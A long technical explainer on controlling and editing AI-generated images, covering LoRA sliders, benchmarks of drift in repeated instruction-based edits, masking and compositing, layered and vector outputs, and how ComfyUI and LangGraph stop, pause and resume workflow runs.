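| Time spent on the result | number of sampling steps | thinking level in Nano Banana 2.1 |

Bounding boxes are rectangles that show where objects should go. For a request such as "put the nebula in the upper left", they give the user more direct control than anything in the original beach workflow. MOSS-Image's strength setting is also close to the control that SEED-X lacked in the beach comparison. A model's developers can therefore add specific, named settings without exposing the model as a graph of operations. However, users of a closed model have to wait for the company to add a control, which workflow users can often do themselves.

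### Learned controls inside a model

People with access to a model's weights have another option, which is to train a new control. The most common kind is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file that modifies the model's weights. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the LoRA supplies two much smaller matrices, A and B, and the program uses

W′ = W + sBA.

The user sets the LoRA's strength, s. At zero, the model behaves as it did without the LoRA, and larger values increase the effect of what the LoRA learned, such as a drawing style. In October 2026, ComfyUI added nodes that apply several LoRAs in order, each with its own strength and on/off switch.

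Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Concept Sliders* to control single attributes, such as a person's age or the weather in a scene. They trained each LoRA to change one attribute while limiting its effect on others. The user can adjust each slider's strength gradually and combine several sliders. In the team's tests, the sliders changed the intended attribute more strongly than earlier editing methods did and interfered less with the rest of the picture. *SliderSpace* (2025) extended the idea by finding many such controls automatically from a single prompt, so the user does not have to name each attribute in advance.

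A slider partly answers the objection that people cannot edit a hidden state they do not understand, because users need to know what moving the slider does, not what each weight means. But the slider's name describes its effect only approximately. An age slider might also change someone's hair or clothes if the model learned to associate those features with age.

Other researchers have looked for controls in the model's internal activity. In *Unpacking SDXL Turbo* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal signals into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. People could understand many of the features, and changing them affected the generated picture. The team also found that one part of the model dealt mainly with composition, another with local details, and a third with colour, lighting and style.

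These controls work with or without a node editor. In the beach workflow, a LoRA node could go between the checkpoint loader and the sampler. If it modified only the diffusion model, changing its strength would rerun the LoRA node, the sampler, the decoder and the save node. A short program that ran the same model without a visible graph could offer the same strength slider, and the user would wait for all 26 sampling steps either way.

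## Changing part of a finished result

Suppose the user likes the beach picture but wants a woman's blue coat to be red. No node in the beach workflow corresponds to the coat, so changing it there means adding nodes to the graph. With an end-to-end editing model, the user uploads the picture and types "make the coat red", which is much less work. Current models are fairly good at changing colours but are worse at keeping the rest of the picture unchanged, especially when the user makes one edit after another.

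### How a model edits from an instruction

Developers train instruction-based editing models on pairs of before-and-after pictures, each with the instruction for the edit. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits a system called InstructPix2Pix with first setting up the task this way.

In a diffusion model, the source picture becomes one more input to the network. For a source picture x and an instruction y, the network predicts the noise as

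ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y), E(x)),

where E(x) is an encoded form of the picture and the other symbols mean the same as before. Sampling then works as usual. FLUX.2-klein-9B, a model that appears in two of the studies below, needs only four steps.

The model therefore generates a whole new picture instead of recolouring the coat's existing pixels, and it has been trained to make most of that picture match the old one. According to a reply in *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-Image-1 "still regenerates the whole image" even when the user marks the area to change.

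Differences can enter at several points. Encoding compresses the picture and may lose fine texture, such as grains of sand, which the decoder replaces with something similar. The network's predictions are also approximate. The shape of the picture can change too. *Banana100* (Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro almost always cropped a picture the first time it processed it. At the highest resolution setting, an image of 5,632 by 3,072 pixels lost 64 rows.

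If an edit turns a coat red, the coat's reflection in wet sand should turn red too. A test for unintended changes therefore can't just count the pixels that changed outside the coat.

### EdiVal-Bench

*EdiVal-Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that separately measures how well a model follows editing instructions and how much it changes things it wasn't asked to change. The benchmark, EdiVal-Bench, has 572 real photographs, each with three instructions that a model carries out in order, for a total of 1,716 edits. The instructions cover nine types of change: adding, removing, replacing or moving an object, and changing its colour, material, text or number, or the background.

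GPT-4o lists the objects in each photograph and writes the instructions. The benchmark tracks which objects an instruction has mentioned and which should still look the same.

The instruction-following score uses an object detector for edits that a simple rule can check. If the instruction is to move a cup to the left of a laptop, the program checks that the centre of the cup's box is now to the left of the laptop's. For colours, materials, text and backgrounds, a vision-language model (a model that interprets pictures and text together) checks the relevant part of the image. A sequence counts as successful only if every edit so far has worked.

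The consistency score compares the current picture with the original photograph:

CC = ½ (s_background + average of s_object over the unedited objects)

Each s is a similarity between 0 and 1, based on features from the vision model DINOv3. These features capture an object's identity and texture, so a small shift in position lowers s only slightly. If an instruction changes the background, the benchmark stops scoring the background from that point on. The overall score is √(IF × CC), where IF is the instruction-following score. A model that returned the photograph unchanged would have perfect consistency but an overall score of zero.

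These are the results for eight of the 16 models, in per cent:

| Model | All edits correct after 1, 2 and 3 edits | Consistency after 1 and 3 edits | Overall after 3 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.0 | 75.9, 55.6, 41.6 | 92.5, 85.9 | 59.8 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 75.2, 55.9, 40.1 | 94.5, 88.5 | 59.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 73.9, 54.2, 38.6 | 93.5, 88.6 | 58.5 |
| FLUX.2-max | 75.6, 55.3, 39.4 | 92.9, 85.8 | 58.1 |
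| GPT-Image-1 | 73.1, 54.9, 38.4 | 81.0, 75.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 72.9, 44.1, 22.6 | 84.2, 78.0 | 41.9 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext-dev | 60.0, 32.7, 16.6 | 95.3, 90.2 | 38.7 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 37.4, 10.7, 2.8 | 76.9, 60.3 | 13.0 |

Much of the fall in the second column occurs because all three edits must succeed. If Seedream 4.0 had a 75.9% chance of success on every edit, all three would succeed about 44% of the time, close to the measured 41.6%. It was therefore nearly as reliable on the third edit as on the first. The same calculation gives 39% for Qwen-Image-Edit, but the measured figure is 22.6%, so this model does get worse when it has to edit its own output.

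The table also shows that a model can do well at following instructions or at preserving the original without doing well at both. FLUX.1-Kontext-dev kept the most of the original but carried out fewer instructions than the leading models. GPT-Image-1 followed instructions almost as well as the leaders but changed much more of the picture. Some of its changes were improvements, at least according to a program that predicts which pictures people like, which rated the original photographs about 4.4 and GPT-Image-1's first edits 6.65. The user who asked for a red coat might also get a different, more attractive beach.

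The difficulty of an edit depends on its type. Nano Banana did relatively well at changing colours and materials but poorly at moving objects or changing their number. "Make the coat red" is therefore one of the easier requests.

The automatic instruction-following score agreed with human raters 81.3% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 85.5% of the time. The score is good enough to compare models, but a few of the recorded failures are probably scoring errors.

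### Banana100

When a user edits a picture several times, each result normally becomes the source for the next edit. Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026), in *ACEdit*, write this as

I_e = G(I_{e−1}, c_e),

where G is the editing model, c_e is instruction number e and I_0 is the original picture. After ten edits, a patch of sky that no instruction mentioned has passed through the model ten times.

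The model learned from clean pictures, but from the second edit onwards it receives its own output, which differs slightly from those pictures. Each pass adds to the difference. Dorfman and colleagues attribute the accumulating artefacts, lost detail and colour shifts to this growing mismatch.

Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues followed the process for 100 steps. They began with 13 AI-generated images, including a skyscraper, a misty forest, a plate of potstickers and an empty wooden table, and used Nano Banana Pro to produce 28,000 new images for more than $4,000. In most runs they asked the model only for an exact replica, so that they could separate the damage from any change in content. A pilot study had found that replication produced similar noise to real edits.

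Visible damage appeared after about five to ten steps. Depending on the picture, it was noise, a green tint or scattered dots. Asking in every prompt for noise to be removed did not help, and neither did running the edits in a single conversation, where the model could still access the earlier, cleaner versions.

The team made real changes only to the picture of the table, asking the model to add one piece of fruit at a time. New fruit sometimes looked clean against an increasingly noisy background. In one run the model stopped adding apples at seven. For three steps in a row, according to the summary of its reasoning, it counted seven apples and confirmed a new total of eight, but the picture still had seven. At the next step it added a whole row. In another run it replaced a papaya with a watermelon instead of adding the watermelon.

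These summaries also mentioned the noise late. The average first mention came between steps 20 and 37, depending on the picture, long after a person would have noticed the noise. A program that relied on the model's own summaries would therefore have accepted many bad results.

Separate quality metrics were not much more reliable. Of 23 automatic measures, only two newer ones, RALI and VisualQuality-R1, consistently ranked the damaged pictures below the clean ones. On BRISQUE, a common measure, lower scores are meant to indicate better quality, but one clean picture scored 34.1 and a very noisy copy, after 20 steps, scored −9.8.

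The experiment is harsher than normal use, because few people copy a picture 100 times and real edits redraw some of it. It also used generated images instead of photographs. But someone refining a picture normally makes five to ten edits in a session. Nano Banana 2, FLUX.2 [dev] and Qwen-Image-Edit also degraded in smaller tests, each in a different way. Qwen-Image-Edit, for example, simplified textures and copied objects from one side of the picture to the other.

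### Longer tests from autumn 2026

Two studies from October 2026 used longer sequences of real edits. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave models 100 pictures with eight instructions each. A vision-language model scored instruction following and consistency from 0 to 10. If either score fell below 6, both counted as zero for the rest of the sequence, because later edits would build on a faulty picture. The team measured visual quality from 0 to 5 by averaging RALI and VisualQuality-R1, the two measures that had worked in *Banana100*.

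| Model | Instruction following, edits 1 and 8 | Consistency, edits 1 and 8 | Visual quality, edits 1 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75, 8.83 | 9.79, 7.51 | 4.17, 4.05 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.65, 7.99 | 9.58, 6.80 | 4.19, 4.20 |
| Qwen-Image-MTEdit | 9.74, 7.45 | 9.54, 6.42 | 4.23, 4.33 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.02, 7.11 | 8.72, 5.81 | 4.22, 4.17 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.73, 6.38 | 9.60, 4.52 | 4.27, 3.75 |
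| BAGEL | 8.69, 1.60 | 9.14, 1.68 | 3.99, 3.06 |

Nano Banana Pro did much better here than *Banana100* might suggest. Its average of 8.83 is possible only if about nine in ten sequences had no failing score in the first seven edits. Its visual quality fell only slightly across eight edits, perhaps because each edit redrew part of the picture. Consistency fell more than instruction following for every model in the table. Both scores collapsed for BAGEL, a unified multimodal model.

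These results look much better than those from EdiVal-Bench, where the best models completed only about 40% of three-edit sequences. The models are newer, but Nano Banana 2 appears in both tests. The difference probably comes from the instructions and from how strictly each test defines success, so neither figure is a general failure rate.

The team trained its own model, Qwen-Image-MTEdit, on data designed to reduce the damage. Errors normally accumulate over a series of edits, so the team had a commercial model draw four successive stages together on one large canvas, then cut the canvas into four pictures. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on these pictures had a quality score of 4.22 after eight edits, while the same model trained on ordinary series of edits scored 3.96.

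Dorfman and colleagues tested ten edits in a row on real photographs, with 252 sequences. Every instruction affected only one object, so a judge could tell what ought to stay the same. They compared the original FLUX.2-klein-9B with their own version, which they had trained on its own outputs over sequences of ten edits. A second model guided that training. It always received the original clean picture and all the instructions so far, so it did not inherit the errors. The scores run from 1 to 5:

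| Version | Quality | Consistency | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 2.73 | 3.03 | 3.31 |
| The same, with nearly unchanged pixels copied back | 2.90 | 3.32 | 3.29 |
| ACEdit | 3.19 | 3.85 | 3.38 |
| ACEdit variant that also receives the original picture | 3.46 | 4.08 | 2.80 |

The extra training took about 4.4 hours on one processor and changed the model through a LoRA with 0.3% as many parameters as the model itself. Much of the drift therefore seems to come from how these models are trained, and developers can reduce it without adding an explicit workflow.

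It does not disappear, though. In one example, an instruction to make a hiker smile also removed the sunglasses that an earlier edit had added. The last row of the table shows a related problem. Given both the original picture and the latest one, the model preserved the scene better but undid some of the user's edits. A stool it had turned yellow at the third edit was blue again by the sixth.

Shorter tests from June 2026 show the same decline. The model in *AnchorEdit* (2026) has a memory of earlier edits, but its success rate still fell from 95% on the first edit to 57% on the fifth. In *Edit-R2* (2026), the consistency score for Nano Banana 2 fell from 87.4 to 76.4 over three edits, and GPT-Image-1's fell from 75.2 to 60.6.

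### OpenAI's newer models

OpenAI has promised precise editing with several releases. *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (December 2025) introduced GPT-Image-1.5 as a model that "makes precise edits while keeping details intact". The EdiVal scores support that claim only as an improvement over GPT-Image-1. Consistency after one edit rose from 81.0% to 94.5%, but one instruction in four still failed.

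Both models are now obsolete. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* lists scheduled shutdowns for GPT-Image-1 in October 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 on December 1.

GPT Image 2.5 followed on September 8, 2026, in a faster version called Flare and a more precise one called Sunburst. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes the model as better at changing only what the user asked for and able to build on earlier edits "without degrading image quality over time". The announcement contains demonstration videos and customers' comments but no measurements of how well the model edits.

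The company's prompting guide for developers is more cautious. It warns that repeated edits "can still change details you intended to preserve" and recommends asking for one change at a time, listing what must stay the same, and checking each result.

OpenAI has also added ways to point at the part of a picture that should change. ChatGPT users can now place comments directly on an image. Developers can supply a markup file, a transparent layer of drawings over the picture that guides the edit, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI Launches GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst* (2026) dates markup editing to the next release, on November 4. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) again promises greater precision and more consistent characters, products and brand details. Users can mark the woman's coat rather than describe it, which helps when the picture has several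 coats, but marking the coat does not lock the rest of the picture.

Some outside evidence comes from The Rundown AI, a newsletter, which reported in September that the two 2.5 models held the top two places on the Arena leaderboards for both image generation and editing, based on preliminary scores. People vote on those leaderboards, so a model can rank higher by making a picture more attractive as well as by preserving the parts that weren't meant to change.

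*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), an October benchmark, tests edits that require reasoning, such as working out the effect of time or of a cause. Sunburst's overall scores on its three measures are 68.1, 96.3 and 98.0, compared with 69.8, 87.7 and 96.8 for Nano Banana Pro. The second measure, on which Sunburst clearly leads, is probably how well the edit preserves the picture's appearance. The benchmark does not test long sequences of edits. No independent test of repeated edits with GPT Image 2.5 or 2.6 appears to have been published, so the claim that quality holds up over time is supported only by OpenAI's own statements.

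### Masks and compositing

A mask is a black-and-white image that marks which part of a picture may change. It can strictly limit changes to that part, or it can only guide the model, in which case other parts may change too.

OpenAI's image models use a mask as guidance. The forum thread on masks quotes the company as saying that GPT-Image-1 "may not follow its exact shape with complete precision". In another thread, *Image editing / inpainting with a mask for gpt-image-1 replaces the entire image*, OpenAI's support staff confirmed this limitation was known and said the older DALL·E 2 had handled masks as users expected. They planned to add precise masking but gave no date.

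To guarantee that the rest of the picture stays the same, the user has to combine the two versions afterwards, which is called compositing. For each pixel,

result = M × edited + (1 − M) × original,

where M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. Values in between give the mask a soft edge. Wherever M is 0, the result contains the original pixel, whatever the model did there.

In ComfyUI, the user could recolour the coat with a short additional workflow:

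1. Load the finished picture and paint a mask over the coat.
2. Encode the picture as a latent and attach the mask to it.
3. Run the sampler with a prompt for a red coat and a denoise setting below 1, so that it keeps the coat's general shape.
4. Decode the latent.
5. Composite the decoded picture into the original through the same mask, and save it.

In step 3, the mask limits where the sampler can change the latent. The sampler keeps restoring the original latent outside the mask, so it generates the new coat with the existing beach in place, and the coat should fit the beach better. But each latent cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, so the edge of the mask is coarse, and encoding and decoding slightly alter the whole picture. Step 5 corrects both problems outside the mask.

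Compositing works equally well with an end-to-end model, because it needs only the two pictures and the mask. OpenAI tells developers to "composite the approved edit into the original image" when a region has to remain identical. Masking inside the sampler, however, requires access to the sampling steps. People who run an open model can do it with or without ComfyUI, but users of a closed model are limited to the masking the company offers.

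The two pictures have to line up. Chen, Wang and colleagues matched features between the panels in their training data and warped the pictures to align them, because the generated versions did not match exactly. The sizes can also differ. GPT Image 2.5 produces images of at least 655,360 pixels, but the beach picture has only 589,824, so the user would have to shrink the edited version before compositing.

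A large photograph has the opposite problem. At 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, it exceeds the model's maximum of about 8.3 million pixels. The user can cut out a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels around the coat, have the model edit it, and paste it back. The model never processes the remaining 91% of the photograph.

Compositing also prevents changes that the user would want. If the mask covers only the coat, the coat's reflection in the wet sand stays blue, but extending the mask to include the reflection can also change the sand around it. Compositing cannot help with requests that affect the whole picture, such as changing the scene to a winter evening, because no region should stay exactly as it was.

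Some programs choose the mask automatically by comparing the two pictures and restoring any pixel that has changed only slightly. Dorfman and colleagues tested this method, which comes from Emu Edit. It raised the consistency score from 3.03 to 3.32 over ten edits, the best result among the three methods they tried that needed no extra training. But it could not distinguish small accidental changes from small intended ones. After a series of objects had been removed from a picture of a garage, pale, blocky patches remained on the wall.

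### Returning to the original

Another way to limit the damage is to start each new edit from the original picture instead of the last result. The user keeps a list of their instructions. When they want a third change, they send the original with all three instructions, so the picture passes through the model only once.

The disadvantage is that the model has to repeat edits the user has already approved, so the coat may come out a different red each time. A long list of instructions is also harder to follow. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches with up to three instructions and found that the better choice depended on the model. Nano Banana followed more instructions when it received them one at a time. Qwen-Image-Edit, which was poor at editing its own output, did better with a single combined prompt.

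Combining this idea with compositing avoids most of the repetition. After each approved edit, the user pastes only the changed region into a master copy, then works on the next region. If the ten edits affect ten different places, each place passes through the model once and the rest of the picture never does. Errors can still build up where edits overlap, as when the user changes the coat's colour, then its length, then its buttons.

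| Remedy | In a workflow | Around an end-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Compositing the edit into the original | a node | an image editor or a short program, with the same result |
| Masking during sampling | built into the sampler | only with access to the sampling steps |
| Cropping, editing and pasting back | several nodes | an image editor or a short program, with the same result |
| Sending the original with all the instructions | reload the original and run again | send a new request, with the same result |
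| Going back to an earlier version | load the saved file | load the saved file |

A workflow records the masks and the order of the edits, so the user can change the second of five edits and rerun the later ones. A program that calls an end-to-end model can keep the same record, which makes it a small explicit workflow with the model as one of its steps. For a single change to a finished picture, it is often most practical to use an end-to-end model for the edit and a few explicit operations to protect the rest of the picture.

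### Neural models that produce editable structure

Some neural models avoid part of the problem by producing results in named or separate parts rather than a flat grid of pixels. The user still can't edit the steps inside the model.

Qwen-Image-Layered, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2025, splits a picture into several layers, each with its own transparency. Ordinary software stacks them to recreate the picture. Where a layer with colour F and opacity α lies over a background B, the visible colour is

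αF + (1 − α)B.

If the woman on the beach has her own layer, the user can move, enlarge or hide her without changing any pixels in the other layers. The user can recolour the coat almost as easily if it has its own layer, but otherwise needs a mask.

The separation into layers is itself a neural model's estimate. The original picture has no information about the sand behind the woman, so the model has to generate it. Her shadow may end up in the sand layer and stay there when an editor moves her. Changing her pose also requires generating her again, because her layer consists of pixels.

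Bria trained its image model, FIBO, on long, structured descriptions that cover the objects in a picture, their colours and positions, the lighting and the camera. A language model first expands the user's short request into such a description. The user can then change one entry, such as the colour of a coat, and generate the picture again.

That edit changes only the intended part of the description, but it can also affect other parts of the picture. FIBO's developers designed the training so that changing one attribute would disturb the others as little as possible, and a fixed seed also helps. But the model still regenerates every pixel, as the beach workflow does when its prompt changes. Structured text makes it easier to specify an edit and to see the user's request, while the remaining details depend on the model.

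Vector graphics offer a stronger guarantee. An SVG file describes a picture as a list of shapes with coordinates and colours. A simple drawing of the beach might contain these lines, with the coordinates left out:

```
<path id="sand" fill="#d9c08c" d="..."/>
<path id="coat" fill="#2a4d9b" d="..."/>
```

Changing the second colour code to `#b3202a` makes the coat red. The sand cannot change, because the program that displays the file draws it from a separate line. Likewise, when a language model writes code for a chart or a 3D scene, the user can edit one value and run the code again, and the result will differ only where the code uses that value.

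OpenAI's image service can now produce SVG files, a feature added in the November release, according to gen-ai.news. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, users can choose an "author model" and how much it reasons, which suggests that a language model writes the file.

| Output | What the user can change exactly | What still depends on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Flat picture | pixels, with a mask and compositing | any new content |
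| Layers | position, size, order and visibility of each layer | new content within a layer and the areas behind objects |
| Structured description | the text of each entry | the entire picture |
| Vector graphics or code | each shape, colour or value in the file | how the model divided the picture into shapes or wrote the code |

The vector graphics in the last row suit logos, diagrams and flat illustrations much better than photographs. A file that imitated the texture of sand would need an enormous number of shapes, and perhaps none would correspond to the coat. Even in a simple drawing, the user depends on the model to group and name the shapes sensibly, because a coat made of 40 unnamed pieces is hard to recolour by hand.

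If the user asked a language model to make that change, it might alter other parts of the file by mistake. But a standard comparison of the old and new versions would list every line that differed, so the user could restore the ones that should have stayed the same.

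## Stopping, pausing and resuming a workflow

A user who sees the wrong sky forming in the preview can stop a ComfyUI run between sampling steps. ComfyUI keeps the output of every node that has finished, but not the half-made picture, because the sampler is a single node that hasn't finished. ComfyUI has no built-in pause, though an extension adds one.

### How a stop works

The stop button sends a request to the server's `/interrupt` address, which Comfy's *Routes* lists as the way to stop the current execution. The code that Mintlify reproduces shows what happens next:

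1. The server sets a flag, a stored value meaning that someone has asked for a stop.
2. The code running the workflow checks the flag at certain points. If it finds the flag set, it raises an exception, a signal that abandons the current operation.
3. The exception ends the node and then the whole run, so no later node starts.
4. ComfyUI sends the browser an `execution_interrupted` message, which names the node that was running and lists the nodes that had finished.

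ComfyUI clears the flag at the start of each run, so a leftover request can't stop the next one.

Comfy checks the stop flag just before a node executes, as a copy of the source code on Hugging Face shows. It also checks during sampling. After each step, the sampler updates the progress bar, and the code that handles the update checks the flag first. This code comes from older versions, but *Request cancellation*, in the documentation for Comfy's current developer interface, also states that a stop takes effect "at node/step boundaries".

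A node that runs without updating the progress bar does not check for a stop request during its work. If the user presses stop while the checkpoint is loading, ComfyUI finishes loading it before stopping. It also finishes running a slow extension node if the developer left out progress updates.

Stop requests also differ in which runs they cancel. On a local server, a request without a run ID stops whatever is running, which could be the next picture in the queue if the intended one has just finished. Mintlify's *GET /queue* explains that a program can avoid this by including the ID of the intended run. Clearing the queue removes only runs that are still waiting. On Comfy's hosted service, Comfy Cloud, the interrupt request cancels all of the user's running jobs, according to Comfy's *Interrupt currently running jobs*. Comfy has since added a request for cancelling a single job.

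### What a stop keeps

ComfyUI stores a node's output only after the node returns it, as a 2024 copy of the code shows. How much a stop wastes therefore depends on which node is running. For the beach workflow:

| When the user presses stop | When the run ends | What ComfyUI keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the checkpoint loads | after loading | the loaded checkpoint and any other finished nodes | nothing |
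| During sampling step 20 | after that step | the ten nodes before the sampler | 20 sampling steps |
| During sampling step 26 | after that step | the ten nodes before the sampler | 26 sampling steps |
| While the picture decodes | before the save node | everything, including the decoded picture | nothing |

Stopping at the point in the third row loses the most work. The picture is almost finished, but the check comes before the sampler returns its latent, so all 26 steps are lost. The user may still have a preview on the screen, but ComfyUI made it for display and can't continue sampling from it.

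With the illustrative timings used earlier, stopping at step 20 discards 6 seconds of sampling. If the user runs the same workflow again, ComfyUI reuses the ten finished nodes and restarts sampling from step 1, which takes 7.8 seconds.

ComfyUI keeps the finished outputs in memory after a stop because the same executor handles successive runs. The outputs are lost if the user restarts ComfyUI or frees its memory, and they can't be reused if the user has turned the cache off.

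### Splitting the sampler

The user can make a stop less wasteful by splitting the sampling between two nodes. blenderneko's *KSampler Advanced*, a community guide, describes a version of the sampler node that can pass on an unfinished latent. Replacing the beach workflow's sampler with two of these gives 14 nodes and 21 connections. Both samplers receive the same model and prompts, and the first passes its latent to the second.

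| Setting | First sampler | Second sampler |
|---|---|---|
| `steps` | 26 | 26 |
| `start_at_step` | 0 | 13 |
| `end_at_step` | 13 | 26 |
| `add_noise` | enable | disable |
| `return_with_leftover_noise` | enable | disable |

The number of steps is set to 26 in both nodes because it determines how much noise should remain at each point. Entering 13 would give each sampler a complete 13-step schedule instead of half of the original one. The first sampler has to return its leftover noise, or it will remove all the remaining noise in its last step, which blenderneko warns can be inaccurate. The second must not add noise, because the latent it receives is already noisy.

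Mintlify's recipe for two-stage sampling sets the step ranges and the leftover noise but leaves out `add_noise`, which is on by default. Someone who followed the recipe exactly would add fresh noise at the start of the second stage.

With two samplers, a stop at step 20 comes during the second sampler's seventh step. The first sampler has finished and its latent is cached, so the stop loses 7 steps instead of 20. The next run needs only the second sampler's 13 steps, which take 3.9 seconds. If a stop is equally likely at every step, the average loss falls from 13.5 steps to 7.

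This works only if the user has fixed the seed. If the seed changes, the first sampler's stored latent no longer matches it, so ComfyUI runs both samplers from the beginning.

### Whether the split changes the picture

The latent is all that passes from one sampler to the other. For some sampling methods that is enough. In the simplest, Euler's method, each step depends only on the current latent x_i, the size of the step h, and the direction d_i that the network's prediction gives:

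x_{i+1} = x_i + h·d_i

The second sampler can calculate d_i from the latent, so the split should produce the same picture, apart from small rounding differences.

A multistep method also uses predictions from earlier steps. A basic example, for steps of equal size, is

x_{i+1} = x_i + h(1.5·d_i − 0.5·d_{i−1}).

If h = 0.1 and the direction for one number in the latent is 2.4 at step 13 and 2.0 at step 14, an unbroken run would add 0.1 × (3.0 − 1.2) = 0.18 to that number at step 14. After a split, the second sampler doesn't have the 2.4 from step 13. If it uses Euler's method for its first step, it adds 0.20 instead.

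The beach workflow's method, `uni_pc_bh2`, also relies on earlier predictions, so splitting it will probably change the picture slightly. Methods that add new random noise at every step have a different problem, because the second sampler starts its own sequence of random numbers. Running the split and unsplit versions with the same seed shows how much the picture changes.

Stopping doesn't add to this difference. In the split workflow, a run that the user stops at step 20 and resumes should produce the same picture as an uninterrupted run, because the second sampler starts from the same latent either way.

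With 26 one-step samplers, you would never lose more than one step by stopping. But `uni_pc_bh2` would then never have earlier predictions to use, and the graph would have 38 nodes. Two or three samplers are probably enough for most people.

### Pausing

Comfy's developer interface has seven statuses for a job: queued, running, succeeded, canceling, canceled, failed and expired. None means paused. Comfy describes everything in the interface as "resumable", meaning a program that loses its connection can later retrieve the job's status and outputs. The job keeps running in the meantime.

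The ComfyUI-pause extension adds the missing pause feature as a node. According to RunComfy's *ComfyUI Pause Workflow Node*, the run halts when it reaches the node and waits for the user to click Continue or Cancel. The node passes its inputs through unchanged, so it can go on almost any connection. RunComfy suggests placing it before a compute-intensive operation such as upscaling, so the user can check the image first.

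In the beach workflow, the user has little to check before the sampler finishes. A pause between the two halves of a split sampler would be more useful if the user also added nodes to decode and display the unfinished picture.

The pause node is limited by how ComfyUI runs workflows. The browser sends the whole workflow to the server at the start, so changing a prompt on the canvas during the pause has no effect on the waiting run. The user has to cancel, make the change and run the workflow again, relying on the cache to supply the results of the finished nodes. ComfyUI also runs only one queued workflow at a time, so the others will probably have to wait until someone clicks a button to end the pause. If the server restarts during the pause, the run is lost.

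Saving the latent to a file avoids all three problems. The user runs the first sampler on its own and saves its output. The next day, they can load the file into a workflow with the second sampler and, if they like, a different prompt. This takes more work than clicking Continue, but nothing has to stay running overnight.

A workflow can also stop itself. Ecosyste.ms' *ComfyUI-ConditionalInterrupt* lists a small extension node that ends the run if its `proceed` input is false. For example, a workflow with a node that scores pictures could stop before upscaling a poor one.

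### Engines that save the state of a run

A cache in memory is enough for a picture that takes 14 seconds to generate. Workflows built around language models often have to wait much longer, for instance until a manager approves a refund, so some of the programs that run them save each workflow's progress to a database.

LangGraph, an open-source library for building such workflows as graphs, saves a snapshot after each step. The snapshot holds the workflow's data and lists the nodes to run next. When a node needs a decision from a person, it calls the `interrupt` function. LangGraph saves the state and returns the question, and the program can shut down. Later, on the same computer or a different one, the program supplies the answer and the run's ID, and LangGraph continues from the snapshot. The person can also change the saved data before continuing, which the ComfyUI pause node doesn't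 allow. LangGraph can also keep snapshots in memory, mainly for testing, but these are lost when the program restarts.

AgentScope, a framework for building AI agents, distinguishes between a session that is running and one that is waiting for a person. Its interrupt request works in both states.

| | ComfyUI after a stop | ComfyUI with a pause node | LangGraph with a database |
|---|---|---|---|
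| Where the finished work is | memory | memory | database |
| Survives a restart | no | no | yes |
| Lets other runs proceed | yes | probably not | yes |
| What the user can change before continuing | any setting, by starting a new run | nothing | the saved data |

LangGraph doesn't save its position inside a node, however. When a run resumes, the node that called `interrupt` starts again from its first line, and this time `interrupt` returns the person's answer. Besides wasting time on repeated calculations, this can do harm by repeating actions in the outside world. If a node emails a draft to a client and then calls `interrupt` to get a manager's approval, the client will receive a second copy when the manager answers.

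The usual solution is to send the email in a separate node before the approval. LangGraph saves that node's result and doesn't run it again when the manager replies. There is still a small chance that the program crashes after sending the email but before saving the snapshot, in which case it would send the email again on resuming.

To close the gap, the outside service has to recognise a repeated request, typically by a unique key that the program sends with every attempt. Programmers call such a request idempotent, because sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. Comfy designed job submission this way, so a LangGraph node that submits the beach workflow could repeat its request after a crash without starting a second run, provided it sends the same key.

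ComfyUI users face the same problem with nodes that call paid services. If a user stops the workflow while one of these nodes is running, ComfyUI has no output to reuse, so the next run sends the request again.

### Cancelling a remote model

A partner node sends its request to another company's server, and stopping the workflow doesn't necessarily stop the work there. In a December 2025 copy of the code that these nodes share, hosted on Hugging Face, a node waiting for a result checks about once a second whether the user has asked to stop. If so, it stops waiting and then sends the provider a cancellation request, but only if the node's developer supplied an address for one.

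The code tries this request once, waits up to ten seconds and ignores any error. ComfyUI can therefore report that the run has stopped while the provider is still generating the picture. Other nodes make a single request and receive the result in the reply. Stopping one of these only closes the connection, which some providers may not detect.

Even a successful cancellation may not save money. Meshy, which sells 3D model generation, refunds all the credits if a job is still in the queue and none once processing has started, according to Meshy's *If I cancel the generation, will my credits be refunded?*

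Comfy charges for its own cloud by time, and its serverless service bills for the processor time used before a stop takes effect. Comfy's *Unexpected credit usage & charges* gives the regular cloud rate as 0.266 credits per second in June 2026, and explains that failed runs can cost credits because Comfy charges during execution. If Comfy treats stopped runs the same way, then with the illustrative timings, stopping the beach workflow at step 20 would cost about 3.1 credits, compared with 3.8 for the complete picture.

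In September 2026, ComfyUI's developers added nodes that let a local copy of ComfyUI run ready-made workflows on Comfy's servers. Their notes, mirrored on GitCode, list a price of $0.001295 per second of processor time and describe cancellation of these runs as "best-effort".

The worst case is a provider that charges in full and has no way to cancel a job. A user who stops the node pays for a picture they never receive, then pays again on the next run. If the job is nearly finished, it is better to let the node complete before stopping the workflow, because the node's output will then be cached.

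### What the graph itself provides

The graph marks the boundaries between nodes and records what each output depends on. Stopping, pausing and resuming each also need support from the engine (the program that runs the graph) or from the node.

| Ability | From the graph | From the engine | From the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | boundaries between operations | a flag and the code that checks it | checks during a long operation |
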